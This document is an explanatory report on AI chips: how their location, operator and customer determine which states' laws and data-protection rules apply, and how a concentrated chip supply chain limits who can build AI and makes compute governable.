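# Access to AI chips and how their location affects which laws apply

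## What an AI chip does and why its location matters in law

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on screens, but there are other kinds, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training. The computing power that these chips supply is usually called "compute" and is measured in arithmetic operations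 or in the number of chips of a given type.

No single chip can train a large model in a useful time. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. One chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Thirty thousand chips working in parallel, with no time lost, would finish in about 39 days. The weights of the largest models also do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the model across several chips, which must exchange results at every step. Developers therefore join thousands of chips with fast connections into a cluster that works as a single machine. They usually keep a cluster in one large data center because communication over long distances slows the work.

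Training produces a model from data. The chips process a very large body of text, images or other material, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The amount of computing required depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses it. Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a request, known as a prompt, and the chips pass it through the fixed weights and return an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but an operator may run many copies of a model and answer millions of requests a day, so inference also fills large data centers.

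Training and inference also differ in how easily they move. A training run occupies one cluster, or a few, for weeks or months, and its location is usually clear. A cloud company can send one inference request to Frankfurt and the next to Kuala Lumpur, and the user will rarely notice. Many cloud companies let customers choose the cloud region, a group of linked data centers in one area, where their work runs. But *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that power, cooling, network delay and reliability restrict where computing work can go.

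A company designs an AI chip, and a manufacturer, usually a different company, makes it in a fabrication plant. An operator installs it with thousands of others in a data center. Developers and their customers then use it, often by remote access, which means over a network and without possessing the chip. Very few companies can design or manufacture these chips, so access to them is scarce as well as valuable. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips also suit regulation better than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy, because officials can find chips, count them and keep them from a buyer.

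### Three facts and two grounds of jurisdiction

A chip in use has a location, an operator and a customer, and each can connect it to a different country. The operator is the company that runs the data center or sells its computing power. It does not have to own the building or the chips. The customer is whoever uses that computing power, and may never visit the country where the chips are.

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, the authority to make rules and apply them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) discusses two that matter for data centers. Territorial jurisdiction covers conduct that takes place on a state's soil or has substantial effects there. Governments invoke this ground most often for data centers, and it gives the host country a claim over the building and what happens inside it. Nationality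 jurisdiction covers a state's own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad, so a government can regulate a data center in another country because one of its own companies operates it. Richardson and colleagues call such an operator a jurisdictional "hook". A state can also use nationality jurisdiction to regulate customers. It may forbid its companies to rent certain chips abroad, or require them to report such rentals.

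Nationality is harder to apply to corporate groups. A parent company in one state may own a subsidiary incorporated under the law of another, and both states can then regard the subsidiary as partly theirs to regulate. Some rules depend only on which company signs the contract. Others use a headquarters test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based.

These claims can overlap, and a legal claim does not guarantee control. A German court may order a company in Malaysia to delete a file, but German police cannot enter the building to make sure it does. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government can compel access to data, restrict the use of compute or enforce its rules depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. In practice a state has most power over what is on its territory. It can cut off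 electricity to a building there, and it can fine a company that has offices and bank accounts there. Operators are therefore useful to their home governments, which can put pressure on a head office even when the company's chips are spread across thirty countries.

A country can overestimate its control if it considers only where its data are stored, because control also depends on who owns and supplies the equipment. Many governments have treated a data center at home as a guarantee of national control, but *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies against that assumption.

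### The vocabulary of data protection

Much of the data that AI chips process is about people, and data-protection law adds further rules for it. Most of the terms come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. This includes a name, a patient number or a set of details that fits only one person. Health data belong to a special category that organizations may not process unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent.

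A controller is the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, which here means an organization and not a chip, handles the data on the controller's behalf. The same company can be a processor for one use and a controller for another. A cloud company that summarizes a customer's documents on instruction is a processor. If it also used those documents to train its own model, it would be a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to the EU's own institutions, warns that the AI industry's terms "provider", "developer" and "deployer" do not correspond to these roles, which depend on who decides what.

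The GDPR covers processing of personal data in the context of a controller's or processor's establishment in the EU, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". It also covers companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. A European company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by renting chips on another continent.

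It may, however, bring a second set of rules into play, those on transfers. The GDPR contains no definition of a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data-protection authorities sit, fill the gap with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The GDPR applies to the sender (a controller or processor) for the processing in question.
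- The sender transmits the data to another controller or processor, or otherwise makes them available to it.
- The recipient is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The European Data Protection Board counts it as a transfer when a support company outside the European Economic Area views personal data on a screen, even if the data stays on a server in Europe. An employee of a Polish company who opens the company's database from a hotel abroad makes no transfer, because no second organization receives the data. The company still has to protect the data, and it may conclude that staff should not take laptops to certain countries. Transfers are lawful only on certain legal grounds. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent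 to the EU's.

People often confuse this with data residency, which is a promise or duty to keep data, or their processing, in a named place. Some residency rules come from contracts and others from statutes, such as Germany's rule for health care, Section 393 of Book V of its Social Code, in force since July 1, 2024. It allows health-care providers to use cloud computing for health data only in Germany, another EU or EEA state, or a country with an adequacy decision, as Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data* explains. The organization that processes the data must also have a branch in Germany, according to heise online's *Consultants*, a report on complaints that the rule is too strict.

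### Why inference counts as processing

AI companies often promise to keep no copy of a prompt once they have answered it. Keeping no copy reduces the harm a later leak could do, but it does not exempt inference from the GDPR. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples include consultation and use as well as storage.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied that definition to a case in which no data were stored. *Judgment of the Court (Eighth Chamber) of 5 October 2023* (2023) concerned a Czech phone app that checked COVID-19 certificates. The app scanned a code, compared the holder's health information with the rules in force and showed a green or red mark. It displayed the data briefly on the checker's phone but did not keep them or send them anywhere. The Czech court that referred the case doubted whether this was processing. The Court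 of Justice held that it was, because the legislature had meant the term to be broad and the app enabled someone to consult personal data and use them.

Applying the judgment to inference is an argument by analogy, since the case was not about AI, but the analogy seems strong. When a prompt contains a patient's notes, the notes travel to the data center, sit in the chips' memory while the model runs, and determine the answer that is sent back. The chips therefore do more with the data than the Czech app did. The EDPS takes the same view in its guidance on generative AI, noting that personal data can appear in prompts and outputs and that a model can reproduce personal data from its training material.

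A hospital might try to avoid these rules by replacing names with codes, which is known as pseudonymization. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents EU governments, agreed a position that would keep the present definition of personal data and add an article to clarify the effect of pseudonymization. Under this position, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data may be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A cloud company that works for a hospital is the hospital's processor, so the clarification would probably not help the hospital. The position is also not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament will start only once the Parliament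 has its own position.

### An invented case: the German hospital

A hospital in Germany contracts with a US company to summarize its patients' notes. The company runs a language model on chips in a data center it operates in Malaysia, and it keeps no copy of the notes after returning each summary. It also rents capacity in the same data center to a Chinese company, which trains its own model there and cannot see the hospital's notes.

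The hospital is the controller and the US company is its processor. The hospital makes a transfer when it sends the notes. This closely resembles an EDPB example in which an Austrian company sends customer data to a processor outside the EEA. Four sets of authorities could claim jurisdiction.

| State | What it could claim authority over | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, with the EU | The hospital's use of the notes, wherever the chips are | Territorial: the hospital is in Germany, and so are the patients who would feel the effects |
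| Malaysia | The building, the chips and the work of both customers while it runs there | Territorial: all of it happens on Malaysian soil |
| United States | The operator's conduct abroad, including the data it holds and the customers it accepts | Nationality of the operator |
| China | The Chinese company's conduct abroad, and its own data and model in Malaysia | Nationality of the customer |

Several entries need qualification. German law may forbid the arrangement, since Section 393 would require an adequacy decision for Malaysia. heise online counts 15 countries with such decisions, and Malaysia is not among the eight it names. The United States may also have a claim through export licenses, which can put conditions on the chips themselves. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to comply with government requests for data,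 wherever the data are. US authorities could use such a law to ask the operator for the hospital's notes during the short time it holds them. China's law would cover the Chinese company's own files. Sharing a data center with the hospital gives that company no access to the notes and China no obvious ground for claiming them.

Each state would also enforce its laws differently. Malaysian officials can enter the data center, and German regulators can order the hospital to stop sending notes. American and Chinese authorities would have to work through the staff and assets that the two companies have in their home countries. If a US order to disclose the notes conflicted with the hospital's duties under EU law, the operator might be unable to obey both.

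If the hospital insists on chips in Frankfurt and the US company serves it from there through a German subsidiary, Malaysia no longer has a claim over the notes, but the United States can still exert pressure through the parent company. The EDPB has considered a similar arrangement, in which a Danish company uses an EU subsidiary of a foreign group and nobody outside the EU can see the data. It finds that this involves no transfer, even though the subsidiary is subject to foreign law. If the subsidiary handed data to a foreign authority, that would be a transfer, and the customer has to weigh this risk before signing.

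## Why a concentrated supply of chips limits who can build AI

Very few companies determine how many AI chips are available. One company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, another manufactures most of the advanced processors, and three more supply the memory. Five American companies own most of the chips in use. A newcomer who wants to train a large model has to compete for that supply, usually by renting chips from one of those five. Supply also limits the choice of location, because a hospital can insist on chips in Frankfurt only if an operator has chips to put there.

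### From silicon to data center

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a disk of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026), and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 110.

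By October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). The company had broken ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven the month before, but the first phase will not be finished until 2029. Until then it can upgrade customers' existing machines and sell new versions that process wafers faster. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

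Most companies that design AI chips have no factories and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make the chips. The largest foundry by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by South Korea's Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including simple parts for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an older estimate that TSMC had about 90% of the foundry market for advanced chips in 2020 and Samsung had the rest.

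TSMC's advanced production lines are full. According to supply-chain sources cited in Chen (2026), *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Apple and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, take most of this capacity, so AI companies are also competing with a phone maker. Building a new plant takes years, and TSMC must then wait for equipment. Tools that used to arrive in three to six months now reportedly take as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

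An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. Their order can change quickly, since Samsung had 15% a year earlier, but no fourth company has gained a measurable share. Counterpoint does not expect the main new memory plants to start production until 2028, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

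A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory on a thin connecting layer called an interposer. TSMC dominates this step too, using a process called CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate). UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers in 2027 and expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them. Packaging seems to be the easiest of these steps to expand. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that put TSMC's capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries has also agreed to make interposers for TSMC, but expects to increase production only in the first half of 2028. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as much testing as the previous generation, so each test machine handles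 fewer chips.

Chip design is concentrated for different reasons, since it depends more on engineers and software than on factories. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center GPUs at over 90%, based on sources from 2021 and 2023. That figure excludes Google's TPUs, but Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them, still finds that Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI compute. A rival can offer a new design without building a factory, but it has to secure manufacturing capacity at TSMC, so in the short run its chips partly replace those of other companies.

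The finished chips go mostly to very large cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Turning delivered chips into a working cluster takes only weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but the operator must already have a building and enough electricity.

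### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. An article on longform.social reports Epoch's estimates of the H100-equivalents held by Microsoft (just under 3.5 million), Amazon (about 2.5 million), Meta (2.25 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million). Epoch estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Google has the most and, given the five companies' share of that total, would have roughly 5 million.

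Much of this capacity is for rent, so ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
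| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. The growth is much clearer, with OpenAI going from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 17 times as many two years later. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

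A developer needs far more chips than one successful training run requires. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other research rather than on final training runs. In 2025, about half of its total capacity went to inference for users. A newcomer that obtained enough chips for a single run would have little capacity left for working out what to train or for serving the model afterwards.

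The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimates for DeepMind and Meta brings the total to about 6.1 million, or 38%. Owners use the remaining chips for many kinds of work, such as choosing advertisements, ranking posts and serving other cloud customers. How scarce chips are for the leading developers therefore depends partly on how owners allocate them.

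A company can reach the frontier without owning chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Cloud partners own nearly all of the capacity the two companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. But both had to persuade a few owners to commit enormous amounts of capacity, and some of those owners compete with them. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, DeepMind, builds rival models.

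### How contracts and prices favor large buyers

When demand exceeds supply, a supplier must choose whose orders to fill, and a customer that can commit to large purchases years ahead has an advantage. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) finds that long-term agreements are becoming more common among large memory buyers. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026*, a report mainly about flash memory (which data centers use for storage), says that SK Hynix has signed such agreements with 14 major customers for at least half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. SanDisk, another flash memory maker, has promised about two-thirds of its fiscal 2028 shipments to eight customers.

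These contracts also protect their holders from rising prices. ITHome reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to prices. TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, by 15% to 20% for DRAM including HBM, partly because long-term contracts cap prices for about half of all purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). By then, North American cloud companies had negotiated multi-year contracts and were ordering more memory beyond them. A small buyer without a contract has no price cap and must bid for the remaining supply.

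TSMC may also soon charge more for late or unexpected orders. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is considering increases of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027, and that customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC has not confirmed the reported increases in packaging prices. Buyers currently have little bargaining power, including TSMC itself. It normally uses its size to get discounts from equipment makers, but this year it reportedly paid the existing prices to make sure its tools arrived on time.

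Universities are in a much weaker position than any of these companies. Sastry and colleagues cite research on a "compute divide" between universities and industry, and say this divide affected how large language models spread. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, either had plenty of computing power or had received large grants from organizations that did.

The training run in the earlier example would take one chip about 3,200 years. A research group with a server of eight such chips would need about 400 years. A university with 1,000 would need a little over three years, and nobody else on campus could use the chips during that time. With 1.7 million chips of the same speed and no time lost, the run would take about 16 hours. Real clusters lose a good deal of time to communication and faults, but that hardly changes the comparison.

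Governments have begun to subsidize compute for researchers and companies outside the large technology firms. These subsidies can pay for many useful experiments, especially on smaller models, but frontier training would require far larger ones. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would equal about 0.6% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Public programs also buy or rent chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, so they mostly change who gets chips rather than increase the total supply.

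### What makes compute governable

The concentration that keeps newcomers out could also make AI easier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues argue this because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people no higher than medium on any of them. These properties depend on conditions that could change.

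AI data centers are **detectable** because they are large. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Such a site needs permits and a large electricity supply, and construction can cost several billion dollars. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers worldwide had more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Detection will remain this easy only if developers keep using large sites. Somebody could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, though this would cost more. After finding a data center, regulators would still need information from the operator to learn what its chips are doing, and collecting it may intrude on customers' privacy.

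**Excludability** means that someone can keep others from using a chip. Whoever possesses the chip can disconnect its power or network, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The power to exclude belongs first to the chip's operator, so a government can use it only if it has authority over that operator or stops the chips from being sold. Once a chip is in a country whose government will not cooperate, the seller's government has lost its simplest means of control.

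Chips are **quantifiable**, so officials can set a threshold and check whether someone has crossed it. They can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Choosing a unit is harder. Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents do not fully reflect performance, because chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory or software reliability. A rule that counts only operations per second could therefore treat two chips alike even though one is much more useful for a particular task. The number also doesn't show what a cluster is used for, which may be weather forecasting.

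**Supply-chain concentration** strengthens the other three. A regulator tracing chips can start with a handful of sellers, and a government blocking a sale needs the cooperation of only a few companies, or of the countries where they are based. This advantage will last only as long as new suppliers find it hard to enter the market. The figures for 2026 suggest that entry remains very hard in EUV lithography and HBM but is becoming somewhat easier in chip design.

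### Efficient algorithms, open models and rival chips

The concentration of chip supply matters only if more computing continues to produce better models. Sastry and colleagues cite studies of "scaling laws", which found that a model's prediction error tends to follow a power law. In simplified form, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the error (called loss), C is the computing used in training, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computing would reduce the error by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction would again take ten times as much. This makes progress expensive and favors developers with the largest budgets. The relationship is less dependable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly as models grow.

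Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for a given model by a factor of ten. A laboratory with 1,000 chips could then build a model that used to require 10,000, and a regulator watching for clusters of 10,000 would miss it. But a competitor with a million chips could use the same method and would still have a thousand times as much computing power. It may even gain more from the method, since Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms and model designs have steeper scaling laws, so they improve more with extra computing. Large clusters also let researchers test more ideas and find such methods first. Greater efficiency therefore does little to close the gap at the frontier, but over time it lets more people reach any fixed level of capability. Controlling chips may only delay the spread of a particular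 capability that worries a government, such as help with designing a pathogen.

Small models raise a similar problem, because some specialized systems perform impressively with little computing. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute would not catch a small model with a dangerous skill, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from those controls.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, let people use a model without paying to train it. They can adapt it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning, which can also remove its safeguards at low cost. Running one copy of a frontier model took perhaps a few dozen chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, and engineers can often compress a model to run on fewer. Serving it to a large public still takes thousands of chips. A university or a small company can therefore do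 serious work with a model it could never have built, and a government that restricts chip sales has little control over people who only run a downloaded model. These users still depend on a developer with a large cluster for the next model, and that developer may decide not to publish it.

Developers might also avoid detection by spreading a training run over many sites. Based on the power use of Amazon's servers, 30,000 H100s in one place would draw about 38 megawatts. Split among 30 sites, they would draw less than 1.3 megawatts at each, and an inspector could easily mistake each site for an ordinary data center. Slow connections between sites have been the main obstacle, and Sastry and colleagues concede that detection would become harder if engineers overcame it. However, the developer would still have to buy or rent all 30,000 chips, so regulators could track sales and rental contracts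 instead of looking for large buildings, if the seller or cloud company kept good records. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats the need for many thousands of advanced chips as something that could change, and lists the viability of compute governance among its open questions.

Rival chips have already reduced Nvidia's dominance of the market. Epoch AI shows that Google has more computing power than any other company because of its own TPUs. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, whose demand is growing with Google's TPU production, to need about 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, or 18% of TSMC's total. Amazon has its own Trainium chips, and Chen reports that its chip-design unit, Annapurna, has obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. This competition gives developers more choice,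 and Anthropic, for instance, was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. But it does much less to reduce the concentration of the supply chain as a whole, because Google and Amazon depend on many of the same suppliers as Nvidia and are among the five largest owners of computing power. Packaging may be an exception, since some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips are due to use Intel's packaging in the first half of 2027, and Google's ninth-generation TPU is due to do so in 2028.

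Huawei is a more serious challenge to the argument, because US export controls have given China strong reasons to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI assigns the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. A government in Washington or The Hague would have little influence over chips that Chinese companies designed, manufactured and used entirely at home. China has parts of such a supply chain. SMIC is close behind Samsung in total foundry revenue, although TrendForce attributes its recent growth to consumer electronics, networking products and supporting chips for AI servers. The Chinese company CXMT had 10% of the ordinary DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. But Counterpoint's figures for HBM include no Chinese supplier, and ASML remains the only source of EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues mention that manufacturers might produce high-end chips without EUV, though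 considerably less efficiently. China may accept that inefficiency, in which case foreign controls would do more to limit how many high-end chips it can make than to stop it from making them.

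## Two counts of the world's AI data centers, by country and by operator

Cloud companies publish the cities where they have data centers but keep the number of AI chips in each of them secret, so working out which governments have authority over these chips requires indirect evidence. A team led from the University of Oxford used cloud companies' customer websites to count the places that offer AI chips for rent. Richardson and colleagues collected public reports on data center projects outside the United States and recorded the nationality of the companies that run them. The Oxford count helps show which countries have jurisdiction based on territory, and the project data helps show which have jurisdiction based on company nationality. A country can appear to have much more of one kind of jurisdiction than the other.

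### The Oxford census of cloud regions

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions of three US companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). These are "public" clouds, meaning that any customer can rent from them. Customers must choose a region, and each company's website shows which chips are available there. In October 2023, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered: the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2023), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to get around US limits on exports to China. They also interviewed ten experts: five researchers, three employees of large cloud companies and two people who worked in policy.

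The count by country includes 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27, the United States had 22, and the other 28 countries had the remaining 52. China led overall, but the United States led in better chips, with 18 regions offering the A100, compared with nine in China. The H100, then the newest, was available only in eight US regions and one in the Netherlands.

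Export controls probably explain why Chinese regions offered older chips. The US government had restricted sales of the H100 to China since its launch, and soon extended the rules to the A800 and H800. No Chinese region offered any of the three. One interviewee thought smuggled chips would mostly end up in private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly broke the rules could lose Nvidia as a supplier. The census would miss chips in those private clusters.

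The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip offered in each. They considered the A100 and H100 suitable for developing models, and the V100 often too slow for training but adequate for inference.

| Category | GPUs in the country's public cloud | Countries in October 2023 | What the government could regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 15 besides the United States and China, including Germany, India and Japan | Training: it could require an audit of data and algorithms before a run starts |
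| Compute South | Only the V100 | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | Inference: it could decide which AI systems may run on local chips |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including Kenya, Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates | Neither, at least through public cloud companies on its soil |

The names "Compute North" and "Compute South" refer to the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. India is the only country in the Compute North that the researchers place in the Global South, and Switzerland is the only one in the Compute South that they place in the Global North. The Compute Desert includes several rich countries, which could compensate by paying for government clusters or using diplomatic influence. Its poorer countries have few such options. The Kenyan startup Qhala, for example, is building a language model for African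 languages on chips it rents outside Africa. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, its employees fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

Export controls cannot explain why most other countries also had older chips. Some interviewees suggested that new chips reach the United States first because Nvidia's distribution is strongest there, in which case other countries should catch up over time. Another explanation is that cloud companies put their largest clusters near the first big AI developers, who were American, and had little reason to duplicate them elsewhere. Developers in other countries could run their training in the United States without losing much performance. Inference is more sensitive to distance, since delays make products like voice assistants annoying to use, so companies spread the chips for it more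 widely. Laws and politics can also keep training within a country or region. One interviewee mentioned European organizations that needed to train large models on data they could not take out of Europe.

Developers can easily move training between countries, which also weakens the regulatory power that Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute to the Compute North. If Sweden, which had one region with A100s, required an audit before every training run, a developer could train in another country instead. The requirement would work better if the developer's data had to stay in Sweden, or if other countries with large clusters adopted similar rules. A country in the Compute South may have more control over services that need nearby chips, although it cannot easily stop its residents from using a model that runs abroad.

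### Regions are not chips

The census's main weakness is that it counts each region once, whether it has fifty A100s or fifty thousand. The interviewees confirmed that quantities vary greatly and that in some regions only a few customers can use GPUs, but none would give figures. They generally agreed that US regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, while Chinese regions might have extra V100s to make up for that chip's lower speed.

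Countries rank very differently by estimated computing power. Epoch AI listed large GPU clusters, including private ones, and estimated their combined performance. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. The table compares this estimate with the October 2023 census and a second Oxford count, which covered nine cloud companies at the end of 2024.

| What the researchers counted | United States | China | All other countries |
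|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22 (22%) | 27 (27%) | 52 (51%) |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, end of 2024 | 26 (20%) | 22 (17%) | 84 (64%) |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

The remaining countries have more than half of the regions but only about a tenth of the computing power. The dates differ, and Epoch's list is incomplete too, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap. Counts of supercomputers can mislead in the same way. The World Bank found that in June 2025 high-income countries hosted 86% of the world's 500 fastest systems but 97% of their capacity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count is also a poor measure of computing power because a data center can be a small server building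 or a campus with 100,000 GPUs.

The 2023 census also left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters. These are large omissions because Google has many TPUs and Meta trains its models on its own clusters. Some private clusters become part of a public cloud once their owner has newer ones, so a country's total can rise without anyone installing new chips.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method because it is cheap and transparent. *The geography of AI compute* explains that the data come from public websites, whereas information on private and government clusters is often unavailable. The OECD now collects the data automatically and updates them regularly. Its count includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and is broken down by availability zone, a smaller unit within a cloud region. The data still don't show how many chips a zone has.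 The highest tier also combines the A100 with Nvidia's much newer B300, so two countries in that tier may have chips that are several generations apart.

### Sovereignty at three levels

The Oxford researchers had left the nationality of cloud companies out of their first study, although they recognized that it mattered. Their next one made it central. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* (2025), divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

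- **Territory:** how much AI compute a country has on its soil.
- **Operator:** the nationality of the companies that own the data centers.
- **Chip maker:** the nationality of the companies whose chips the data centers use.

Which level matters most depends on what a government is worried about. If it wants to inspect a data center, it needs the building on its territory. If it fears that a foreign government will order the operator to hand over data, a domestic building will not help much, but a domestic operator might. A domestic operator gives little protection against an export ban, since it still has to buy chips. Attracting data centers can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but they use its electricity, water and land.

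The study covered nine companies with about 70% of the world market, adding the European providers Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries (the NZ Herald gives 32), and 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training. EU countries had 27 of the regions, and the United States had 26.

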